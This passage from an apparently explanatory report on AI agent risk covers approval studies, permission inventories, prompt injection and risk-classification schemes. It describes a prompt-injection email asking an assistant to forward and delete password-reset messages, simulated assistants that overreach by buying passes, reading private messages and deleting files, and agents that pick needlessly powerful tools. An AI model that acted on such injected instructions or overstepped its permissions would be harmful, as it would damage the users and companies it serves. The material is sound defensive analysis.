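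This method takes few resources and avoids the risk of running the agent. But the researchers' agreement varied a lot between attributes. On Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools. Settings can also be misleading, since an AutoGen agent set to "always" ask may still carry on after a delay if its developer has also configured an automatic reply. One agent may consult the user while several others behind it work with no human input. The code also doesn't show whether the person answering knows enough to answer well.

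Feng and colleagues suggest testing an agent with a person on standby. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and it counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, the person gives only approvals and refusals in the next round, then adds advice, and so on until the agent passes. The least involvement the agent needs to pass determines its level.

An agent that cannot proceed without approval will stall in the first round, so this procedure detects real checks. However, it can also rate an agent's autonomy too low because the agent is incompetent. If the email assistant never asked the owner anything and got half its replies wrong, it would fail the first round and could end up with a low level, even though it sent every wrong reply without supervision. The tester should therefore also record which actions the agent took without asking. Tests are also limited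 because a person on standby in an experiment is probably paying more attention than a shop owner on a busy Saturday.

People use the same tools very differently, so it matters to measure agents in use, as Anthropic did with millions of interactions in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave coding agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. The developers were not a representative sample, and most of the variation remained unexplained. Still, a company that assigns one autonomy level to "AI-assisted testing" will probably misjudge how much autonomy many of its staff give their agents.

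Usage data is available only after deployment and includes few examples of rare failures. It can show that somebody clicked "approve" but not whether they read the request. Many teams also don't have the data, since only 20% of the developers in the survey logged or audited their agents' actions.

If the methods disagree, the assessor should use the highest level any of them gives. A setting that permits unsupervised deletion is a risk even if nobody has used it yet, and a mandatory approval step doesn't help much if everyone clicks through it.

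### When an approver makes a difference

Yan tested whether people stop an agent that goes beyond its task. In the experiment, 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions involving email, a calendar and an airport trip. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's goals. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

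Yan compared three ways of giving permission. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions first, let eight through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

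| Permission design | Participants | Average requests per person | Overreach blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model reviews first | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Person sets rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

Even the people who saw every action approved about 40% of the overreaching ones. Some of these approvals are easy to defend. In that group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Without that action, the approval rate falls to 32%. But 35% also let the assistant read their recent bank transactions, and 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

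The rules did worst because participants rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they were asked about. Only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence that oversight works.

The experiment was a simulation in which nobody could lose real money or files. The three designs differed in several ways at once, so Yan cannot say why the people with rules approved more. They blocked less than the first group, and that difference remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but their difference from the group with the model did not. Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group, though the original random sample gave similar results.

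Approval rates in real use are even higher. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and by August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, and a careful person would approve them too, so the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users are more selective about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval.

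Better evidence comes from a study that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most requests with automatic checks. The testers were also not protecting their own projects, so real users may well do better. But even if real users refused three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve more than half.

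The problems with human oversight of AI agents also occur with other automated systems. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to follow a machine's suggestions and ignore correct information that contradicts them, and they have studied it in cockpits, intensive care units and nuclear power plants. An operator who spends months watching a system work also has fewer chances to practice the skills needed when it fails.

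Expertise and awareness of the risks do not seem to solve the problem either. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% versus 43%). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, so it does not seem to arise only because heavy users hear about more problems.

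Sixty-five developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of seven types of action, they reported approving the action without close review more often than other developers did. This is the most worrying result for a risk classification because it means an assessor can't assume that people will be more careful when the stakes are high.

People also know that their attention slips. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said stopping to click every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

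In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected "diffs", which show exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands and access to secrets. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense that people check more closely when they have something concrete to look at.

Anthropic's solution was "auto mode", in which a second AI system, a classifier, reviews the agent's riskier actions. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans in August 2026. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the paid testers were given, and it may well be safer than a tired person who has stopped reading. But the agent now does more without a person, so its autonomy rating should go up under the definition used here. The assessor can count the classifier separately as a safeguard with its own failure rate. In an earlier evaluation by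 Anthropic, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers rely on).

### A test for real oversight

An approver should lower a deployment's autonomy rating only if the answer to all four of these questions is yes:

1. Can the person see the action? They need to know its effects as well as the command. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 31 of 290 incident reports partly to uninformative requests like this. Another common factor, in 80 reports, was that users had turned on automatic approval.
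2. Does the person have time? If an agent makes 200 requests a day and each takes two minutes to check, the approver needs six hours and 40 minutes.
3. Can the person judge it? They need enough knowledge to recognise a bad action, and they must be able to refuse without getting into trouble for delaying the work.
4. Can the person stop it? A refusal has to block the action even if the model ignores it, and an emergency stop has to work before the damage is done.

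If any answer is no, the assessor should rate the deployment as if nobody were checking. A company can test its approvers by occasionally inserting fake dangerous requests, as in Anthropic's study, and counting how many they refuse. The fake requests must never be carried out, and staff should know that these tests happen.

At the water utility, the operator might see only a valve's number and the words "close: yes/no". The operator can refuse, but can't judge whether closing the valve would send a pressure surge through the main. Showing the predicted pressure would help, provided the prediction doesn't come from the same software. The operator also needs time to judge each request. If the software proposes 300 valve movements in an eight-hour shift, the operator has an average of 96 seconds for each, even with no other work. The utility could let the software move small valves by itself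 and require approval only for the few large ones that could burst a main. It should then rate the control of the small valves as fully automatic.

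## Listing what the system is permitted to do

Suppose two companies each use an AI agent to process suppliers' invoices. Both agents work alone and must ask a manager before making a payment, so they get the same autonomy rating. The first can only read invoices from one folder and add payments to a queue. The second runs under the finance manager's account, because that was quicker to set up. That account can also change suppliers' bank details and delete the company's ledger without approval. If the second agent entered the wrong bank details for a supplier, the manager could approve the next payment as usual and send the money to a stranger.

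The agents' purpose and approval settings don't show this difference, so permissions need a separate step. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cybersecurity agencies from five countries, states that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. This is slightly overstated, since a more reliable model is less likely to misuse the same access. But permissions limit how much harm an agent can do when something goes wrong, whereas reliability mainly affects how often that happens.

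This step identifies the system's action space, which is everything it could do with its permissions, including by combining them. A list of tools is not enough. Stein (2026) explains in *How are AI agents used?* that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser with the user's login, or a code runner with an access key. An assessor who saw no Drive tool could therefore wrongly conclude that the files were out of reach.

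### The inventory

The assessor lists seven things:

1. Tools. The entry should cover every function the model can call, because one connection to a ticketing service may let the agent search tickets, edit them and administer the whole service.
2. Accounts. An agent that uses an employee's account can do everything the employee can, and the logs may not show which of them did it.
3. Credentials. These include any password, key or saved login that the agent can reach, even if nobody meant the agent to use it. The assessor should note when each one expires.
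4. Data it can read. The assessor should mark anything that outsiders can write, such as incoming email.
5. Things it can change. Besides files and records, these include messages it can send, equipment it can move, backups, logs and its own permissions. If an agent can edit its own permissions, the rest of the inventory describes only where it starts.
6. Spending limits. A limit on each payment does not limit the total. An agent that may spend $500 at a time and makes one payment a minute can spend $720,000 in a day.
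7. Other agents. Some agents can start sub-agents and pass their permissions on. Others can send requests to an existing agent that has more access than they do.

The last item matters because an agent can act through systems that have more access than it does. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with little access gets a trusted system to act for them. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

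The assessor should copy the entries from each service's permission settings, not from the agent's instructions. File deletion stays on the list even if the prompt includes "never delete files", because the agent can still delete them. Actions that need approval also stay on the list, because the autonomy rating covers whether the approval works.

### Why a browser counts for more than a ticket search

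The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published a taxonomy of agent tools in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts. The taxonomy, in *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, groups tools by what they let a model do. Perception tools let it observe sources such as a database or the internet. Reasoning tools, such as calculators and planning programs, help it work things out. Action tools let it affect its surroundings directly, for example by running code, logging in to a website or moving a robotic arm.

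Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, adapted CAISI's work and also separated narrow-purpose from general-purpose tools. A narrow-purpose tool works in a constrained environment, such as one company's booking system. A general-purpose tool works in an open-ended one, such as the web. These are some of Stein's examples:

| | Perception | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow purpose | Search for tickets on Ticketmaster | Work through biomedical research questions | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase |
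| General purpose | Search the internet | Check any website for accessibility | Control a computer with mouse clicks |

General-purpose action tools widen the action space most. A ticket search adds one line to the inventory, while a browser adds whatever any website lets a visitor do, plus everything allowed by the accounts the user is already signed in to. A code runner can add even more, because the agent can write programs for jobs its other tools don't cover, and those programs can use the machine's files, network connections and logins.

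A browser also brings in text from strangers, and Anthropic points out that every webpage, embedded document and advertisement could contain malicious instructions. NIST's second taxonomy accounts for this by combining what a tool may do (read, make limited changes or make any change) with whether its environment is trusted. A coding agent in a trusted code repository and an agent that operates a whole computer can both make any change, but the coding agent reads text from known people, while the other reads text from anyone.

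The labels give only a first estimate of a tool's risk. A narrow tool that sends cryptocurrency can empty a wallet, and a general-purpose code runner is much less dangerous in a sandbox (sealed off from the rest of the machine) with no network or logins. Generality is also hard to judge. Stein had an AI model label the tools and asked human experts to check samples. The experts agreed with 81% of the labels for perception, reasoning or action (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7), but with only 72% of the labels for narrow or general (0.3). An assessor who is unsure should treat a tool as general-purpose until someone has established its limits.

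### An office assistant on a laptop

Suppose an employee of a software company installs an AI assistant on a work laptop. The assistant can read the employee's mail, browse the web and run code. The laptop also holds a saved login to the company's cloud account, left over from an old project. Nobody intended the assistant to have this login, but any program the employee runs can use it.

| Permission | What it allows alone |
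|---|---|
| Read mail | Reading confidential messages, but not sending or deleting them |
| Browse the web, signed in to nothing | Reading public pages, filling in forms and downloading files |
| Run code, without using any login | Changing or deleting files on the laptop, and sending them over the internet |
| Saved cloud login | Nothing, until a program uses it |

With access to email and a browser, the assistant can paste a confidential message into a web form, which has the same effect as sending it. It could also take over any account that needs only an email to reset the password, by clicking "forgot password", opening the link it receives and choosing a new password.

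With the code runner and the cloud login, the assistant can run the cloud provider's command-line tool and do whatever the employee's account allows. If the employee is an administrator, that includes copying customer data, renting expensive servers and deleting databases along with their backups.

If the assistant has all four permissions, an email from a stranger could set off that deletion. The assistant could also delete the databases by mistake. If the employee asks it to free up some storage, it might find the cloud account and delete what look like old copies. No row of the table lists "Delete the customer databases", and nobody at the company decided to allow it.

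An assessor can't check every combination. Four permissions form only 11 groups of two or more, but 20 permissions form more than a million. It is easier to follow the access outward:

1. Write down everything the system can reach now.
2. For each item, ask which further accounts, machines or credentials it opens, and add them.
3. Repeat until nothing new turns up.

For the office assistant, the first round includes the files on the laptop, including the cloud login, and the accounts whose passwords can be reset by email. The second adds the company's servers and databases, and a third might add a payment service key stored on one of those servers. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also recommends testing permissions in combination. It warns in particular against combining sensitive data with a way to send it out, or a command line with unrestricted network access.

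The inventory includes a harm that the permissions allow even if the current model seems too weak to cause it. A weak model might never find the route from a mailbox to a database on its own, which makes the harm less likely. However, an attacker can write out the steps for it, and the company may later switch to a better model without changing any permissions.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts text where an agent will read it, and the agent treats it as an instruction. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of an email as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably separate the user's instructions from any in the email. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) gives an example in which an attacker emails an assistant and asks it to forward its owner's password-reset messages to the attacker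 and then delete them. The attacker doesn't need to break into the mailbox, because the assistant already has access. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it from "jailbreaking", in which users trick a model into saying something it shouldn't.

The danger depends on the tools as well as the model. VentureBeat reported test results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts at an attack failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers allowed 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the success rate over 200 attempts only to 57.1%.

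Models have since become much better at resisting prompt injection. In June, Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organisation, still considered it an "unresolved problem". But according to The Decoder, no attack succeeded against the later Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. OpenAI also describes its GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

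These results make a successful attack much less likely, but they don't justify leaving it out of the inventory. If each browser scenario were an independent trial, a model that failed 2% of the time would still pass all 129 about 7% of the time. An attacker can also send the same email to thousands of assistants.

### The lethal trifecta and the rule of two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a combination of three things that lets an attacker steal data through an agent:

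- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside world

Removing any one of them blocks this kind of theft. Willison prefers this to filters that try to spot malicious text, because a filter that catches 95% of attacks still lets some through. The third item is the hardest to remove completely, because even loading an image or a user clicking a link can send out stolen data in the web address.

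The trifecta leaves out damage that involves no theft. If a malicious webpage gets an agent to delete a database, the attacker does not need to receive anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and covers this case. Under Meta's rule, an agent may do no more than two of the following in one session:

- A: process untrustworthy inputs
- B: access sensitive systems or private data
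- C: change something or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not run on its own. A person must approve its actions, or the company must have another reliable way to check them. Meta illustrates the choices with an imaginary email bot. Without A, the bot reads only mail from trusted senders. Without B, it works in a test environment that contains nothing sensitive. Without C, it can send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person checks the draft.

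The rule has a large gap for anyone worried about catastrophes. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that can change production systems but reads only data from trusted authors. It complies because it has B and C without A, but it could wipe those systems by mistake. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and calls it a supplement to other security principles.

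It can also be hard to tell whether an agent really lacks A. The software company's repair agent might read only the company's own server logs, but those logs can include text that visitors typed into the website. The rule also covers only one session at a time, so an agent that saves notes could carry a malicious instruction into the next session. If the company relies on human approval, its reviewers may do no better than the paid testers, who refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

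The office assistant fails both tests. Removing its browser would not help, because strangers can still email it and the code runner can still reach the internet. The company could split it in two instead. One assistant would read mail and write summaries, with no browser, code runner or other way to send anything. The other would browse and run code in a sandbox that holds no mail, logins or company files. Each would have only two of Meta's three properties, but the employee would have to copy questions from one to the other by hand.

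### Remedies and what they cost

Least privilege means giving a system only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes five levels at which a company can apply it to an agent. For the original office assistant, they might look like this:

- Tools: the assistant has no code runner unless its job requires one.
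- Steps: it cannot open the browser while it is only summarising mail.
- Details of a request: it can search messages about one project, but not the whole mailbox.
- Data: the mail system hides bank account numbers before passing messages on.
- Delegation: a sub-agent that formats a table receives the table and nothing else.

Each restriction can block legitimate work, interrupt the user or slow the agent down. Somebody also has to predict which permissions a task will need, and *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that such estimates can be too narrow or too broad. Users complain when a narrow estimate stops the agent halfway, but usually nobody notices a broad one, so unused permissions pile up. OpenAI warns that controls that make ordinary work difficult can push staff towards tools their company doesn't supervise.

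A company could skip this work and leave every tool available if it could trust the agent to pick the least powerful one that would do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 models did this on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools that could all do the job, three of which had more power than necessary. For example, a calendar question needs only a tool that reads the calendar, but an agent might choose one that also opens email and files.

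Six of the 11 models used a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%, but temporary faults such as connection errors made even good models do it more often. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 tasks, but in 35 others it used one after trying two weaker tools. Newer models may choose better, but removing the unnecessary tools prevents their use by any model.

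Credentials that expire after each task limit how long a thief or a faulty agent can use them, but the agent may have to stop and request new ones during a long job. Stopping an agent doesn't cancel credentials it has already passed to another service, so the company has to revoke those separately.

Read-only access prevents an agent from changing the records it reads, so a person or another system has to make any changes. It suits the many jobs that only require an answer. But it does little to prevent leaks if the agent has another way to send data out, and leaks are irreversible.

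Separate test and production accounts let an agent make its mistakes on a copy of the real system. The company has to maintain the copy, and somebody has to check the agent's work and move it into production. A fix that works in testing may still fail in production, and a copy of real customer records is as sensitive as the original. The separation fails entirely if the test machine holds a production login, as the employee's laptop did.

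Companies can make many actions reversible by moving deleted files to a bin for 30 days, saving old versions and keeping backups where the agent cannot reach them. These measures take up storage and can conflict with a duty to erase personal data. Some actions also remain irreversible. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an assistant that removed a stranger from a gym class's waiting list and could not undo it. The directorate and its partner agencies still advise putting reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices for agents mature.

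A spending cap should limit the total over a day or month, and the bank or cloud provider should enforce it. A tight cap may stop the company from adding servers on its busiest day. A cap also restricts only how much the system spends. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that renews a subscription to document-signing software because it is about to lapse. The payment is within the limit, but the agent has committed the company to a contract that nobody asked for.

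Once these limits are in place, the assessor should review the inventory again and record the worst thing the system can still complete before an independent check. OpenAI calls this the "maximum completed effect". For the original office assistant, it was the loss of the customer databases and their backups. After the split, it might be a misleading summary of an important email, or a web form sent to the wrong place. If this effect is worse than the event used to set the stakes rating, the assessor has to redo the rating. The company should repeat the inventory whenever a tool changes, since an update can give a read-only connection write access.

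## Combining the ratings into a risk class

The assessor now has to combine three findings into a risk class: the worst credible outcome of the deployment, how much people actually check the system, and what the system can reach. US military engineers have done something similar for software since at least 2012, and several groups published schemes for AI agents in 2026. A bad formula can put a system that could kill hundreds of people in the same class as a shop's chatbot.

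### The US military's table

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) sets out how military programmes look for hazards in their equipment and software. For most hazards, engineers combine the severity of an accident with its probability. Past data do not show how often a single software function will fail, so for software they combine severity with the software's degree of control instead.

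The standard has four levels of severity. Meeting one criterion is enough, and environmental damage can also set the level.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to just under $10 million |
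| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to just under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Under $100,000 |

A single death is therefore catastrophic, and the financial threshold is a hundredth of the one in California's SB 53. These low thresholds suit an engineer who has to keep one vehicle from killing its driver. But an assessor who used them to look for threats to society would have to classify a warehouse forklift as catastrophic, because it could kill a worker.

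Engineers then put the software in one of five control categories:

1. Autonomous: the software controls potentially dangerous equipment, and nothing can reliably detect a fault and step in before an accident.
2. Semi-autonomous: it controls such equipment, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in. This category also covers displays that an operator must act on immediately to prevent an accident.
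3. Redundant fault tolerant: it issues commands that a person or another control system must complete, and several independent safeguards cover each hazard.
4. Influential: it gives operators safety information, but they don't need to act on it to avoid an accident.
5. No safety impact: it neither controls dangerous equipment nor provides safety information.

Category 3 requires the independent safeguards as well as an approval button. The following table gives the level of checking required for each pair of ratings, where 1 is the strictest.

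| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At level 1, engineers analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At level 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at level 3 they can also skip the design analysis. Level 4 requires only safety tests, and level 5 requires no analysis or testing.

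The Department of Defense warns that this table "is not an assessment of risk". Level 1 means engineers have a lot to check before anyone can say how risky the software is. If they skip the work, they must record the software's contribution to risk as high, and the programme's manager must either pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of a high risk. Likewise, a strict class for an AI system sets how much evidence the company needs, and that evidence may later show that the system is safe.

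GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists a September 2023 revision as the current version of the standard. Pentagon slides titled *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) reported in October 2024 that a technical group had identified 62 gaps in it. The Pentagon was considering whether to revise the standard or replace it with a civilian one.

### Three schemes for AI agents

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score agents from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on 12 dimensions:

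- How it works: its autonomy, the scope of its decisions, whether its actions feed into one another, and its control over other agents
- What it can affect: its authority to act, the systems it reaches, the scale of potential harm ("blast radius"), and whether anyone can undo its actions
- What it does with information: its memory, the sensitivity of its data, the harm it could do by piecing data together, and the routes by which data can leave

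The assessor also assigns the agent one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels. An agent is high-risk if any dimension scores 3 or its autonomy level is 5. It is medium-risk if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and low-risk if every score is 1 and the average is below 1.5.

The average never changes the result, because without any 3s, an average of 1.5 requires at least one 2, which already makes the agent medium-risk. In practice, the highest score determines the risk class. Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. Their example is a decision support system that averages only 1.42 but is high-risk because it handles regulated data.

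The drawback is that agents reach the top tier too easily. Long-term memory alone puts an agent in the same tier as a robot whose mistakes are irreversible. When Liu and colleagues scored seven typical kinds of agent, four came out high-risk, three medium-risk and none low-risk. Even a tool that only suggests the next line of code was medium-risk.

Scoring is also subjective, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They describe transaction agents as able to execute payments, yet give them a 1 for authority to act, a score the rubric defines as "read-only or advisory". A 3, the score for full authority to execute transactions, would have moved these agents from medium to high risk.

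Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a formula for financial institutions. Impact (I) runs from 1 to 10 and measures the most harm a wrong or manipulated output could do. Autonomy (A) runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. The tool score (T) adds up points for each tool:

- 0.5 for reading internal data
- 1 for reading external data
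- 2.5 for making reversible changes
- 5 for making irreversible changes, such as wire transfers

T cannot exceed 20. The risk score is:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

The maximum total score is 38. An agent is in the top tier if it scores 28.5 or more, the middle tier if it scores at least 15.2 but less than 28.5, and the lowest tier if it scores below 15.2. A trading agent with an impact of 10, autonomy of 5 and a tool score of 13 gets 30 + 5.2 = 35.2, which is in the top tier.

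The cap on T stops harmless tools from adding too many points. In one of Narayanan and Nagaraj's examples, a program uses 60 read-only tools to index logs. The cap cuts its tool score from 30 to 20, and the program stays in the lowest tier with a total of 9.2. However, the cap also hides important differences, since four tools for wire transfers score 20, the same as 40 tools that only read internal data.

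Singapore's government published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) updated it in May with industry feedback and case studies, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

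IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has assessors consider two lists of factors rather than apply a formula. Factors affecting impact include the setting's tolerance for error, access to sensitive data, and the range and reversibility of actions. Factors affecting likelihood include autonomy, task complexity and exposure to outside systems. Treating autonomy as a likelihood factor is sensible, as the example of the water utility's valves showed.

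One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can turn such factors into classes. Dayos, a business software company, built an agent to handle the company's internal IT requests. It rated each type of request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the person who made it; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
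| 30% | Diagnosing failed connections between systems | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Production deployments, security changes, permission changes | Nothing |

Keeping the agent away from the riskiest tenth is a stronger safeguard than asking someone to approve its actions there. But rating requests by type can hide high-stakes exceptions. Resetting an intern's password is low-stakes, while resetting an administrator's password for an impostor could give the impostor control of the whole network. Granting an access request also changes someone's permissions, which Dayos otherwise doesn't let the agent do. Dayos may have other controls for these cases.

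### What anyone has tested

There is little evidence that any of these schemes picks out the deployments that later cause harm. Liu and colleagues scored typical agents instead of real ones and did not check whether independent assessors would agree.

Narayanan and Nagaraj ran a simulation with 17 invented agents. When they made one top-tier agent fail, their rules blocked the six agents that depended on it and left the other ten running. They prove that this result follows from how they define blocking. They also used the simulation to test, on synthetic data, a method for detecting changes in an agent's reasoning. Neither part of the simulation tested whether the risk scores are right.

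Singapore's framework has had the most contact with companies. More than 60 gave IMDA feedback on the first version, and several have described how they apply measures like those it recommends. Dayos reports that its agent replaced an older ticketing system within 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study shows that a company can run a tiered system, but it doesn't give error rates or compare the system with another way of sorting requests.

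In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) described a similar gap in the older method. Many organisations had adopted tables of frequency and severity, partly because of military and national standards, but little research had tested whether the tables improved decisions.

### Why multiplying ranks goes wrong

A rank only puts things in order. An impact of 10 is worse than an impact of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying ranks treats them as amounts, so the result can be badly wrong.

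Suppose one agent edits a shop's product photos without supervision. It has an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 5, so I × A is 10. A second agent operates the gates of a dam above a town, and an engineer approves every movement. Its impact is 10 and its autonomy is 1, so I × A is also 10. If the two agents have equal tool scores, Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula gives them the same rating.

Suppose the photo agent's worst error would cost $10,000 and the dam agent's worst error, a dam failure, would cost $1 billion. Even if working without approval makes the photo agent's worst error 100 times as likely as the dam agent's, the expected loss from the dam is still 1,000 times as large.

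The dam agent would stay in the lowest tier even with the maximum tool score, because its total would be 6 + 8 = 14, below the 15.2 needed for the middle tier. Narayanan and Nagaraj require top-tier agents to pass tests against prompt injection before deployment. Lowest-tier agents, including the dam agent, get the lightest testing and need only checks on the distribution of their outputs.

Narayanan and Nagaraj designed the formula for banks, not dams. Their example of an impact of 10 is an agent that can write to a trading system without human confirmation, so a bank might never give a supervised agent a 10. That would make the problem worse, because supervision would lower both the impact score and the autonomy score, and the formula would count it twice.

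Cox found related problems in tables of frequency and severity. A typical table can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller risk higher. According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), Cox's analysis shows that a random ranking can beat the table when severe events tend to be rare and minor ones frequent.

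The more severe AI risks are often the less frequent ones. Suppose a company rates frequency and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Its chatbot almost certainly causes a $20,000 loss each year, so it scores 5 × 2 = 10. Its grid software has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a $2 billion blackout, so it scores 1 × 5 = 5. The company would deal with the chatbot first, even though the chatbot's expected annual loss is about $20,000 and the grid software's is $10 million.

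*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing ranks with measured quantities and probability distributions. That is the better method where data exist, but a new agent has no record of rare disasters, so a precise probability would mostly be a guess. Cox called for using risk matrices with caution and explaining the judgements built into them, not for abolishing them. Julian Talbot, who defends risk matrices, agrees with that advice.

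The military's software table avoids multiplication but still has ties. It requires level 3 checking both for autonomous software that could make someone miss a few days of work and for influential software involved in a hazard that could kill. This tie is easier to defend than the one between the photo agent and the dam because, by definition, no operator has to act on influential software's information to prevent an accident. The table still requires the stricter level 2 checking when a person must complete the software's commands and a fault could kill.

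### Letting the highest stakes decide

A company can avoid the dam problem by putting a deployment in the top class whenever its worst credible outcome is catastrophic, however closely people supervise it. For other deployments, effective supervision can lower the class by one. The following table shows one way to do this.

| Worst credible outcome of one incident | People effectively check consequential actions | They don't |
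|---|---|---|
| Minor: under $100,000 and no injuries | Class 1 | Class 1 |
| Serious: an injury, or $100,000 or more | Class 1 | Class 2 |
| Severe: a death or permanent total disability, or $10 million or more | Class 2 | Class 3 |
| Catastrophic: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | Class 4 | Class 4 |

The two lower limits come from the military standard and the top one from California's law. A small company should lower the financial limits, since a $2 million loss might force it to close. "Effectively" means the approver can see, judge and stop the action, and has time to do so. The inventory of permissions has no column because it was already used to help choose the outcome.

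The rule covers only the size of an incident, so a hiring tool could be in Class 1 and still need bias tests and an appeal process.

The rule ignores probability, so a system with excellent safeguards stays in Class 4 unless the company makes the catastrophic outcome physically impossible. But the class only determines how much evidence the company needs, and strong evidence can justify running a Class 4 system.

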